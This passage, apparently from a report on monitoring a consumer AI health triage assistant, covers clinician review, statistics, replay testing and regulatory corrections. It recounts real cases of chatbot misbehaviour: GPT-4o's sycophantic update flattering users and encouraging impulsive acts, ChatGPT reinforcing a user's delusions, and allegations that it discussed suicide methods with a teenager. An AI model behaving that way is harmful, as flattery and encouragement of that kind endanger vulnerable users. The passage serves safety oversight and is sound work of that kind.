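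Those edits are a free source of monitoring data, because a hospital can compare the draft with the final version. A patient at home doesn't correct the assistant's advice before acting on it, so a manufacturer has to pay for the kind of review that radiologists do as part of their job. Peter Elkin, a committee member, cautioned that a single clinician's change to an AI output is not always correct, and suggested using several experts or follow-up data.

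Clinicians can disagree, as OpenAI's reviews of mental health conversations showed, so the startup could have two clinicians read each conversation separately and bring in a third when they differ. It should keep the original judgements, since frequent disagreement about one type of conversation may mean that the definition of failure is unclear.

If the startup shows clinicians only flagged conversations, the clinicians will come to expect a failure, or grow tired of false alarms and start dismissing them. Mixing in unflagged conversations, without labelling which are which, would help with both problems. Clinicians should also record their judgement before they learn the outcome, because anyone who knows that the user had a heart attack will find the warning signs at turn 5 more obvious than they were.

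Reviewers also need a standard to judge against. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA is considering using either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. The panel is the better choice for emergencies, because the startup needs to know that its assistant missed the heart attack even if a typical clinician on a busy phone line would have missed it too.

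It is less clear who should employ the reviewers. The FDA's paper suggests independent clinicians. At the 2025 meeting, Jacobson thought developers should do the continuous testing while the FDA audited their process, whereas Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent organizations to take part in the monitoring. An audit could combine internal and independent review. The startup's own reviewers would do the routine reading, and once a year an outside group would draw several hundred conversations from the logs and judge them again without seeing the first reviewers' judgments. The outside group should choose the conversations itself, because the startup might otherwise provide only its best ones.

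### Repeating the tests

Re-benchmarking is the cheapest of the FDA's three methods because it needs no real conversations. The manufacturer reruns its prelaunch test cases and compares the results with the original thresholds. The Paragon Health Institute recommends a similar check for some AI devices, using the test data from the premarket review. Innolitics has proposed running tests every night, so that a company would quickly notice if its cloud supplier changed the model without telling it.

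Testing on a fixed schedule would fill a gap in the current rules. The FDA's quality regulation requires a manufacturer to verify its product again after changing the design, but as Lenz points out, a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. A scheduled test doesn't depend on anyone noticing a reason to run it. The startup should run each case several times, because the assistant may pass once and fail the next time even if nothing has changed.

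Public benchmarks are risky for this purpose. The FDA's paper mentions contamination, where a model was trained on the test questions, and saturation, where scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Private test cases avoid contamination as long as they stay private.

A deeper weakness of scripts in multi-turn tests is that the scripted user mentions the tight chest at turn 5 whatever the assistant has said. A real user may mention it only if the assistant asks, or may leave the chat at turn 4. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models that did well when given the full scenario helped real people far less, and a re-benchmark of complete scenarios would have missed the difference.

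One answer is to have another model play the patient. Researchers from MIT told the 2025 meeting that they test with simulated personas, which lets them try dangerous situations without using patients' data. Simulated patients can respond to what the assistant says, but they may be more articulate and forthcoming than people who are frightened or in pain. The startup could make them more realistic by copying users' habits from its logs, such as sending vague first messages and mentioning symptoms late. It should keep a fixed core of tests so that results stay comparable, and add new cases whenever reviewers find a new kind of failure.

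Drift monitoring tracks changes in real-world use. The committee recommended comparing incoming data with the data used for training, but a startup that uses another company's foundation model doesn't have the training data. It can use its first month of conversations as the baseline instead. Useful measures include users' ages and languages, the length of conversations and the share of users the assistant sends to emergency care.

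Some measures could give an early warning. If the assistant used to ask 80% of users with chest symptoms whether rest helped, and after an update asks only 50%, the startup can investigate before it hears of anyone coming to harm. (Deciding whether such a change is more than chance requires separate statistical methods.)

### Finding out what happened to the user

Even a perfect reviewer can't tell from a transcript whether someone who stayed home was ill. The startup's plan includes a follow-up survey, but the people who fared worst are the least likely to reply.

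A second, smaller survey can correct for some of this. Suppose the assistant advised routine care for 1,000 users with chest symptoms. Of these, 300 answer the message, and three of them (1%) report that they turned out to have an emergency. The startup then picks 100 of the 700 who didn't answer and, with their earlier permission, phones them or checks their medical records. If four of them had an emergency, the estimate for all 700 is 28. The total is 31 in 1,000, about three times the rate among those who replied.

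Health records avoid the problem of non-response and are more reliable about diagnoses, but they are harder to get. Kottler, whose company works with hospitals every day, told the committee that measuring outcomes on a large scale was difficult without access to comprehensive electronic records. An assistant offered by a hospital could link conversations to the hospital's own records. The startup sells directly to the public, so it would need each user's consent and agreements with many health systems or insurers. Speakers at the 2025 meeting proposed a national registry to track the long-term results of generative mental health products, which would spread that work among manufacturers.

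Follow-up can reveal failures that no reviewer or grader would catch. If several users who had unremarkable conversations about back pain are later found to have had the same serious infection, the startup may learn that its assistant should have been asking about fever. But a bad outcome does not prove the advice was bad, since some people with heart attacks will have described only indigestion.

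### Privacy and the conversations nobody can read

All of this requires strangers and software to read what people have written about their bodies, their families and their state of mind. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported that panel members at the 2025 meeting asked who owns the data in a chat and what the company might later do with it. At the 2024 meeting, the American Medical Association said patients should be able to opt out of having their data used.

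The strongest objection to monitoring is that it could make the product less safe. Someone with suicidal thoughts may not mention them if a stranger might read the message, and the assistant then can't direct that person to help.

Separating safety review from other uses would address part of the concern. The Therabot team stored messages on servers that complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and never used them to train the model. The startup could make a similar promise and let users refuse to have their messages used for training or marketing. It could also remove names before review and prevent reviewers from copying text out of the system. EU data protection law restricts the use of health data but allows processing necessary to ensure the quality and safety of medical devices, where EU or national law provides for it.

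It is harder to decide whether users should also be able to refuse safety review. For a regulated device that gives advice about emergencies, there is a good case for making limited review a condition of use, provided the company says so plainly before the first message. If users can refuse, the company will know least about privacy-conscious users, who may be the ones asking about overdoses, abortion or abuse.

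Deleted and private chats create the same gap. Suppose 20% of conversations are private, and the assistant fails in one in 2,000 of the visible ones. If it fails ten times as often in the private ones, the overall failure rate is about one in 700, but reviewers would still measure one in 2,000 from the logs.

A grader could check a private chat as it happens and save only the date, the model version and the type of failure. This keeps the text private, but the resulting counts are hard to interpret because an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the grader's specificity is enough to make them useless. The grader described above flags 1.0445% of conversations, and it would flag 1% even if the assistant never failed. If its specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, the expected false alarms would be about 1.1% of conversations, which is more than the total flagged, and the estimated number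 of failures would be below zero.

The startup therefore needs to read at least some of the private chats that the grader flags. When a chat is flagged, the app could tell the user that the advice may have been wrong, urge them to seek care, and ask whether a clinician may read the chat. Many people will say no or will already have closed the app, but the warning would still be worth sending because it might reach someone with chest pain before they go to bed.

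## Telling a real signal from noise and judging cause

Suppose the startup's clinicians normally confirm about 40 under-escalated conversations a week. In the week after an update, they confirm 58, although people used the assistant as much as before. The startup has to decide whether the assistant has become worse or the increase is due to chance and, if it has become worse, whether the update caused it.

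### The duty to report trends

As adopted in 2017, Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the EU MDR, requires manufacturers to report a "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. The duty applies only if the increase could also significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk, and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks. The manufacturer compares the observed frequency with the frequency it predicted in its technical documentation, over an observation period set in its surveillance plan.

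This leaves an odd gap for health assistants, because Article 88 does not cover an increase in missed emergencies. A missed emergency will usually be a serious incident, which the manufacturer reports individually. Article 88 covers lesser failures, such as telling people with a broken wrist to wait a few days. The startup must still watch for a rise in missed emergencies, because its plan must contain thresholds for reassessing risk, but it has no separate duty to send the authorities a trend report about that rise. *Medical Devices Post Market Surveillance* (2006), from the IMDRF's predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force, recommended trend reports for both kinds of event, since only the manufacturer has the data to calculate a reasonable rate.

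The Medical Device Coordination Group published its guidance on surveillance, MDCG 2025-10, on 19 December 2025. According to Casus Consulting, a plan should document the statistical methods, thresholds and intervals for formal analysis, such as monthly or quarterly, before any trend appears. *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes the guidance as leaving the choice of "methods, parameters, values, processes, and tools" to the manufacturer.

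More detailed guidance on trends was still a draft in September 2025, as Casus Consulting (2025) noted. The draft, MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), also lets manufacturers choose their statistics. An earlier version, MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), gives examples of reportable trends. In one, minor incidents become common enough to move from "remote" to "occasional" in the company's own risk analysis. In another, which applies only to diagnostic tests, a test's real sensitivity is lower than its maker claimed. That example would suit a symptom checker well, but the draft doesn't list it for devices under the EU MDR.

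The United States has no equivalent duty. The FDA once proposed that manufacturers send it statistical trend analyses in monthly reports, but dropped the idea in *Medical Devices; Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995). It concluded that the benefits did not justify the cost to industry, and that it could analyze the reports itself by computer at low cost. Dropping the analyses probably saved little, because the FDA expected its changes to the proposal to save about $31 million, and $29.1 million of that came from dropping training requirements. The FDA also has to analyze the reports without a reliable count of uses, which the manufacturer of an online assistant has.

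US manufacturers must analyze complaints under their quality systems, and under eCFR's *§ 803.53* a trend analysis can trigger a five-day report. The FDA can also warn the public about an "emerging signal". According to Hughes Hubbard's *New FDA Guidance on Medical Devices* (2016), this is new information that supports a link between a device and an adverse event and that the FDA has judged could affect patients' care or the device's balance of benefit and risk.

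### What to count

A rate needs a denominator, and a conversational product has several possible ones. The MDCG's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, another draft, lists options including units distributed, tests performed and "episodes of use". A conversation is reasonably equivalent to an episode of use, but the startup could also count turns or users. These invented figures all describe the same ordinary week.

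| Unit | With a confirmed failure | Total | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 64 | 1,600,000 | 4 |
| Conversation | 40 | 200,000 | 20 |
| User | 36 | 120,000 | 30 |
| Conversation involving an emergency | 40 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A company that wanted to look safe would publish the first row. The rate per turn is also easy to change by accident. If an update makes replies shorter and the average conversation goes from eight turns to 16, the rate halves even though there are still 64 bad replies. The rate per conversation falls if the app starts a new conversation every time the user reopens it.

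For missed emergencies, the last row is the most useful because questions about vitamins don't dilute it. But it includes only emergencies that someone recognizes, so one that both the grader and the reviewers overlook is left out of the failures and the total.

The startup also has to decide which countries to include. The Coordination Group's 2024 draft counts events worldwide, whereas the Global Harmonization Task Force would include only markets where people have an established way of reporting events. The Task Force's older advice is safer here. If the startup launches in Polish before its grader can assess Polish conversations, it might add 100,000 conversations and no confirmed failures, and its failure rate per conversation would fall by a third.

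### How surprising is 58?

When many conversations each have a small, independent chance of failure, the weekly number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of 40, the probability of exactly *k* failures is e<sup>−40</sup> × 40<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!. The probabilities for 58 or more failures add up to 0.44%. If nothing had changed, the startup would see a week this bad about once in 227 weeks, or a little over four years.

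The calculation assumes that the assistant hasn't become worse, so it doesn't show a 99.56% chance that it has. To estimate that chance, the startup also has to consider how plausible a change was before it saw the count. A weekly count of 58 right after an update deserves more suspicion than the same count in a month with no updates.

The startup's original plan would have missed this increase because it called for an investigation only when under-escalation exceeded 3% of emergencies, and 58 out of 2,000 is 2.9%. A threshold based on the expected count works better. With an average of 40, the probability of a count of 56 or more is 0.97%, so an alarm set at 56 would go off by chance about once every two years.

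#### Too many alarms

A startup that watches separate measures for chest pain, asthma, self-harm and so on will get more false alarms. If it has 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%. Over a year, it should expect about ten. (Real measures overlap, so the weekly chance would be somewhat lower. Under-escalation among women is part of under-escalation overall.)

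Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. If all 20 measures had an expected count of 40, raising each alarm threshold from 56 to 63 would bring the weekly chance of at least one false alarm below 1%. But if the update really had raised the average to 58, a threshold of 56 would catch the change in about 62% of weeks, and a threshold of 63 in only about 27%.

The startup could instead wait for a second high week. Two weeks in a row of 56 or more would happen by chance in about one in 10,000 pairs of weeks, but a given pair would detect a real rise to 58 only 39% of the time. The Global Harmonization Task Force generally looks for a sustained increase, though it recommends reporting a sudden large jump at once, even if it doesn't last. A workable compromise would be to start checking at 56 and bring in senior staff at 63 or after a second week above 56.

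#### When the calculation is wrong

The 0.44% figure is correct only if the expected count is known. If the startup estimated it from the four previous weeks, which had 160 failures in total, the chance of a week as bad as this one rises to about 1.1%. The chance also rises if failures cluster by user. If every affected user had two bad conversations, the startup should compare 29 affected users with an expected 20, and a count that high would occur by chance 3.4% of the time.

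A change in how the startup finds failures can look like a change in the assistant. Suppose the startup improved its grader in the same week, so that it caught 87% of failures instead of 60%. Confirmed failures would rise from 40 to 58 even though the assistant was no worse. The startup should avoid updating the grader and the assistant at the same time, or run the old and new graders on the same conversations.

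The expected count can also rise. If the startup recalculates it every month from recent weeks, it will soon reach 58. The Task Force accepts that the baseline moves after an increase, but says the manufacturer must find the cause and bring the rate back down.

### Why shares of reports are a poor guide

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular problem, a method called disproportionality analysis. If 20% of the reports about one drug mention liver injury, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 20 and someone should investigate. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* covers this method as well as increases in the frequency of reports.

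The method transfers badly to health assistants. Suppose the FDA holds ten reports about the startup's product, eight of them coded "False Negative Result", while 1% of reports about all other devices have that code. The resulting ratio of 80 would be weak evidence of a problem, because an assistant cannot leak, overheat or break inside a patient, so missed conditions are bound to make up most of its reports. With only ten reports, coding two or three of them differently would also change the ratio considerably.

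Comparing the startup with other health assistants avoids the first problem but creates another. If eight in ten reports about those products also describe false negatives, the ratio is 1, even if every product uses the same faulty foundation model. The ratio also wouldn't change if an update tripled all of the startup's failures, because 24 reports out of 30 is the same share as eight out of ten.

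A drug also has a limited number of approved uses, while people can ask an assistant about anything. An update that made the assistant too reassuring might add one report of a missed stroke, one of sepsis and one of an ectopic pregnancy. In a search by diagnosis, these would look like three unrelated cases. Comparing each condition's share of failures is more useful inside the startup, where staff have many more failures to examine and can see, for example, whether asthma accounts for a larger share than last month.

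### Replaying the conversation

An engineer can test the suspected update by running the same conversation on the old and new versions. In the chest-pain case, each version would get the first 11 turns and the user's message about the aching arm. Replies vary from run to run, so the startup needs many from each version. It should also change the model and the system instructions separately. Invented results from 200 replies for each combination of model and instructions might look like this:

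| Replies recommending routine care | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 24 |
| New model | 78 | 80 |

Here the new model is the problem, since the instructions make almost no difference. The startup could then repeat the test on all 58 conversations. It expected about 40 failures anyway, so the update probably caused about 18, and repeating the test can suggest which ones. It has to rerun both the old and new versions, because some of the 58 conversations will have failed by chance and would go well if the new version were run again.

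Replay can also test whether an early mistake led to a later one. The engineer replaces the reply at turn 5 with one that asks whether rest relieves the tightness, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the advice at turn 12 improves. Because the user's messages stay the same, replay shows how the assistant responds to a given history but not what the person would have done.

A case from 2025 shows how much the starting point matters. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could break internet encryption. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, reporting for *The New York Times* that August, had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash take over the conversation at several points. Both models continued much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described the theory to Gemini in a fresh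 chat, it replied that the theory had close to zero chance of being true.

A fair replay has to start from early turns as well as late ones, because ChatGPT had helped write the history that misled the other two models. A company that replayed only the late turns could conclude that its own model was not at fault because any model would have encouraged Brooks.

### Comparing users before and after

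Replay covers only conversations the startup already knows about. The startup can check whether the update harmed users in general by comparing their results before and after it, but the comparison is unreliable if the mix of users also changed. For example, an advertising campaign might bring in older people that same week, raising emergencies from 2,000 to 2,900 while total use stays level. An unchanged 2% failure rate would then produce 58 failures instead of 40.

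Giving the update to a random half of users removes most of these problems, since both halves experience the same week, but it takes time. If the old version fails 20 people a week and the new one fails 29, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 13% of the time. After four weeks, with 80 failures and 116, the figure is about 0.6%. By then the new version would have failed 36 more people than the old one, and a replay might have shown the startup the same problem in an afternoon. Random assignment is a good way to introduce an update that looks safe, but it is hard to justify continuing once the startup has good reason to think the update is dangerous.

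Statistics can also miss serious harm when the outcome is common for other reasons. The US suicide rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 1,400 of every ten million users would die by suicide in a year even if the assistant had no effect. If it caused 70 more deaths, the total would be 1,470, but ordinary variation alone would produce a total at least that high about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the company knows about every death, which no company does.

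### Judging an individual case

In a clinical case review, experts examine one person's case using the conversation, the medical records and, where possible, interviews. For the user who had the heart attack, a cardiologist could estimate when the artery became blocked and how much heart muscle earlier treatment would have saved. It is harder to establish whether the user would have sought treatment earlier without the assistant. The user may sincerely say yes, but people remember their intentions differently once they know the outcome.

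Reviewers of drug reactions can ask whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient took it again. This test rarely works for conversational health assistants. If an assistant misses a heart attack, nobody can repeat the event to test the cause. A delusion may fade when someone stops using a chatbot, but the person may have stopped because the delusion was already fading.

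Experts can also disagree about what the harm was. In the *Times* report, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but a therapist who had met him did not think he was psychotic. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had been a useful tool for two years and then changed without warning, inducing delusions in a man with no history of mental illness. OpenAI described his case and others filed with it as heartbreaking, and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support. Replay could help test Brooks's claim that the product changed, if OpenAI has kept the earlier versions.

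The dispute over cause is sharper in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. They also say OpenAI had weakened its safeguards, and that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

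OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work.

Both accounts of the transcript could be accurate. An assistant can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give harmful encouragement in other replies, so a count of referrals is weak evidence about the conversation as a whole. His use may have increased because ChatGPT was drawing him in or because he was getting worse.

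An earlier history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed either. It makes it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but users with that history are also the ones who most need the safeguards to work. OpenAI's point about its terms of use bears more on legal responsibility than on whether the replies influenced him.

A court has to decide whether the company is legally responsible for a death. An investigator looking for a fault in the product can ask a narrower question, such as whether that version of ChatGPT, given the same long history, gives dangerous replies more often than in a short conversation. The investigator can test this by replaying the history, and the result could justify a correction even if nobody can establish whether Adam Raine would have lived.

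## Correcting the assistant and controlling model changes

Suppose the startup concludes from the replay that the new foundation model caused the extra missed emergencies. It can switch back to the old model within minutes, but it still has to find out why the new one failed, tell regulators and users, and make sure its fix doesn't cause a different kind of harm.

### Corrective action

ISO 13485, the standard behind the FDA's quality rule, requires the manufacturer to review a failure, determine its cause and decide what to do about it. The manufacturer must then check that the action doesn't make the device less safe, and later review whether it worked. The effort should be in proportion to the harm.

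Switching back to the previous model stops the failures but doesn't remove their cause. The startup released a model that was more likely to reassure people having heart attacks, so its release tests were also flawed. If those tests contained only single messages, the startup needs to add multi-turn conversations, or the next update could fail in the same way.

Conversations already under way still contain the faulty model's reassurance, which could mislead the old model just as Allan Brooks's chat history misled other models. The startup could therefore restart every open conversation about symptoms, keeping the user's messages but leaving out the assistant's replies. It should also delete any notes that the faulty model saved for later chats.

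### What a recall means for an online assistant

The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a way of removing or correcting products that violate the laws the agency administers. Manufacturers usually act voluntarily, although the FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. If a company runs an assistant on its own servers, it can recall the assistant without users having to return anything.

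eCFR's *21 CFR Part 806* defines a removal as taking a device away from where people use it, and a correction as repairing, modifying or relabeling it there. Restoring the old model is a correction. eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals* requires the manufacturer to report a correction made to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation that may present such a risk. The report is due within 10 working days of starting the correction, unless the manufacturer has already given the FDA the information in a device report. "Risk to health" includes temporary or reversible harm, so the startup would probably also have to report a repair that stopped its assistant from telling people with broken wrists to wait.

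Improvements that don't reduce a risk to health are exempt from reporting. A company that updates its assistant every few weeks might include a safety repair in a routine release and call it an improvement. eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provisions* makes this harder to hide by requiring manufacturers to keep records of all corrections, including those they don't report.

In the EU, restoring the old model would be a field safety corrective action, which a manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market. Article 87 of the EU MDR requires the manufacturer to report the action before taking it, unless it has to act immediately. That exception covers a model that tells people having heart attacks to stay at home. The manufacturer must also send users a field safety notice that identifies the device, explains the fault without understating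 the risk, and tells them what to do.

### Telling people who received bad advice

Once the startup restores the old model, the faulty one can't advise anyone else. But the repair doesn't help anyone still waiting for a routine appointment that the faulty model advised them to book.

The startup should contact all 58 users with confirmed failures on the day it confirms them. The update probably caused only about 18 of the failures, but all 58 users received advice that wasn't urgent enough. A message might read:

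> On 14 July, our assistant suggested a routine appointment for your symptoms. That advice may not have been urgent enough. If you still have chest tightness or arm pain, or if either comes back, call an ambulance now.

The grader will have missed some cases, so the startup should also search the logs for other users who described possible warning signs and received routine advice. Most of them will not have had an emergency, and sending them all the same message could fill emergency departments with healthy people. It would be better to ask these users whether they still have symptoms and offer them a call with a nurse.

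The startup would need to send a text message or email as well as show a banner in the app, because people who have lost confidence in the assistant may never open it again. The preview on a locked phone should say only that there is an important safety message, in case someone else sees it. The startup can't directly contact people who used the assistant without an account, so it would also need a public notice. Some users will reply that they ended up in hospital, and the startup will have to assess whether to report these new events.

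### Which changes need permission

If the FDA cleared a device by comparing it with an existing one, the manufacturer must make a new submission for any major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The same test generally applies to changes to a De Novo device. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets the test and records its reasons, which an FDA inspector may later examine.

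| Change to the assistant | New FDA submission? |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the greeting | No |
| Restoring the authorized version after a bad update | Usually not |
| Telling the model to ask whether chest tightness eases with rest | Depends on how much the advice could change |
| Replacing the foundation model | Probably, unless an authorized plan covers it |
| Starting to recommend insulin doses | Yes |

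In the EU, the notified body must approve any change to a Class III assistant that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. For a Class IIb assistant, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and their contract may require more.

The term "significant change" comes from the EU's transitional rules for devices still certified under older law. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on those rules generally treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not a security update or the correction of an error that poses no safety risk. The guidance doesn't directly govern a new assistant, but by its reasoning a new foundation model would be a significant change even if the app looked the same.

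#### Plans that the FDA authorizes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for a change before it is ready to be made. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in 2022, and Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) describes the agency's final guidance on them. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Because the plan is part of the marketing submission, Crowell advises companies to start on it while they are designing the product.

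The startup's plan might allow it to adopt later versions of the same supplier's model on these conditions:

- In 5,000 simulated multi-turn emergencies, the new version's under-escalation rate is at most half a percentage point above the old version's.
- Over-escalation rises by no more than two points.
- Neither rate becomes clearly worse for any age group, sex or language.
- Independent clinicians read 500 of the conversations and find no new kind of dangerous advice.
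- The startup releases the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and can restore the old version within an hour.

If the new version fails any of these conditions, the startup can't release it under the plan.

Hall Render points out that manufacturers may find it hard to specify changes to generative AI in advance. Nobody can describe a foundation model that doesn't exist yet. The startup's plan instead specifies the tests that any new model must pass. Innolitics' founder has described such a plan as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The approach is reasonable, but it won't catch faults that the tests don't measure.

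### When the supplier changes the model

Change control assumes that the device maker decides when its product changes. If a supplier updates the underlying foundation model, the maker may be selling a different product without knowing it. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering controls that range from documenting a change in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining FDA authorization beforehand.

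ISO 13485 already partly addresses changes made by suppliers. A manufacturer's purchasing information must include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making any change that affects whether the product meets the agreed requirements. When the manufacturer learns of a change, it must determine whether the change affects the device. These rules suit suppliers of batteries and plastics, who usually know what the buyer needs. A model supplier can't easily tell which updates will affect advice about chest pain, so the startup should ask for notice of every change.

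#### Pinning a version

With version pinning, the startup's software requests a specific, dated version of the model instead of the latest one. The startup can then test a new version while its users stay on the old one.

Pinning has limits. Suppliers retire old versions, and a supplier could change its safety filters or computing setup without changing the version name, so the startup still needs its nightly tests. A pinned model also keeps its faults. If the supplier releases a version that responds better to suicidal users, those users will keep getting the worse replies while the startup tests it.

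The startup could avoid unannounced changes completely by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. It would then have to maintain the model itself and might have to accept a less capable one.

#### What the contract should say

Hall Render advises companies to review their contracts for versioning, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. For the startup, this could mean:

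- 90 days' notice before the supplier changes or retires a version, including changes to its safety filters
- access to the old and new versions at the same time during that period
- immediate notice of urgent security changes, with a description of what changed
- a warning if another customer finds a fault that could affect medical advice
- records that let the startup establish which version wrote a particular reply

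The supplier's warning about faults affecting other customers matters because device makers don't normally see each other's complaints. If ten assistants use the same faulty model, each maker may have to report its own correction, while the supplier normally has no such duty.

A small company may not be able to get these terms from a large supplier. It should at least have a fallback, such as another model that has already passed its tests. If it has no fallback and a sudden change fails the nightly tests, it could turn off triage and show users a fixed list of emergency symptoms until it has a safe version.

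#### Testing before the switch

Wilson Sonsini explains that the FDA is considering repeat benchmarking, both on a schedule and after events such as a change in the underlying model. For a planned change, the startup should repeat the benchmarking before any user talks to the new version.

Running more tests makes it easier to rule out that a new model is worse than the old one. Suppose each model misses 20 of 1,000 simulated emergencies. The new model's true miss rate could still plausibly be a full percentage point higher, or 3% instead of 2%. If each model misses 100 of 5,000, that margin falls to about half a point. Simulated conversations are cheap enough to make the larger test practical.

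### Master files for foundation models

Even a cooperative supplier may not want to show its customers how it built its model. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give the agency this information in a confidential Foundation Model Device Master File. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing its contents.

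In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to an existing arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule can keep its recipe from drug companies but disclose it to the FDA, which needs it to assess drugs that use the capsule.

According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on health tests and for different patient groups, its safeguards, and the supplier's commitments about updates. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use.

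The main objection is that suppliers have little reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" in its paper, as Innolitics reports. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large supplier's business, and preparing a file takes work. A supplier may also worry that a written list of its model's medical failures would be used against it in court.

Innolitics thinks a file could help a supplier stand out from its competitors. If FDA reviews went noticeably faster for devices whose suppliers had filed, device makers would favour those suppliers, and this could happen. It is less likely to work if only one or two suppliers offer a good enough model.

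A file would also do little about unannounced changes, because it describes the model as it was when the supplier wrote the file. The most useful part of the file for surveillance is the commitment to give notice of updates. The startup can't see or enforce the file, so it needs that commitment in its contract too.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows how a company can detect and undo a harmful model change. ChatGPT wasn't regulated as a device, so OpenAI had none of the duties described above. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account.

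The update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

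The released model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI said in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

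The table compares OpenAI's actions with what the rules would have required if ChatGPT had been a device.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What device rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Launched despite some testers' doubts | Test the change against safety requirements and record whether it needs a new submission |
| 24–25 April | Released the update without announcing it | Obtain authorization first if the change could significantly affect safety |
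| 26–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback | Evaluate complaints and decide whether any event is reportable |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system instructions to reduce the harm | Test and document the patch; in the EU, report it and notify users |
| 28–29 April | Restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours | Check that the restored version works |
| 29 April–2 May | Published two explanations | Report the correction to the FDA by 9 May |

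If the correction had also required a five-day report, and OpenAI had become aware of that on Sunday 27 April, the report would have been due on 2 May.

Device rules would probably not have made the rollback faster. OpenAI began undoing the update three days after completing its release and published its first explanation 10 days before an FDA report would have been due. The rules would have mattered more before the release, when they would have required OpenAI to assess the combined update for safety and justify its decision in writing.

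Even so, a predetermined change control plan might not have stopped the update. If the plan had used OpenAI's existing launch tests, the update would have passed them. A plan for a health assistant should therefore let clinicians or expert testers block a release when they see a problem that the tests don't measure. OpenAI later made a similar change, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the test results looked good.

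OpenAI also acknowledged that it had communicated poorly about the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it included too little about them in the release notes. The company promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to describe their known limitations. In its account, OpenAI describes explaining the problem publicly but doesn't mention contacting individual users who had received harmful replies. Under the EU MDR, OpenAI would have had to send users a field safety notice.

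### When the repair fails

The startup could also keep the new model and repair it. The invented results below compare three repairs. The keyword rule is an instruction to recommend urgent care whenever someone mentions chest pain. Blanket caution is an instruction to recommend the emergency department whenever the model can't rule out a serious illness. With a symptom summary, before each reply the assistant lists everything the user has disclosed, checks the whole list for emergencies, and asks a question if it's unclear whether there is one.

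| Test result | No repair | Keyword rule | Blanket caution | Symptom summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed when described in one message | 4% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
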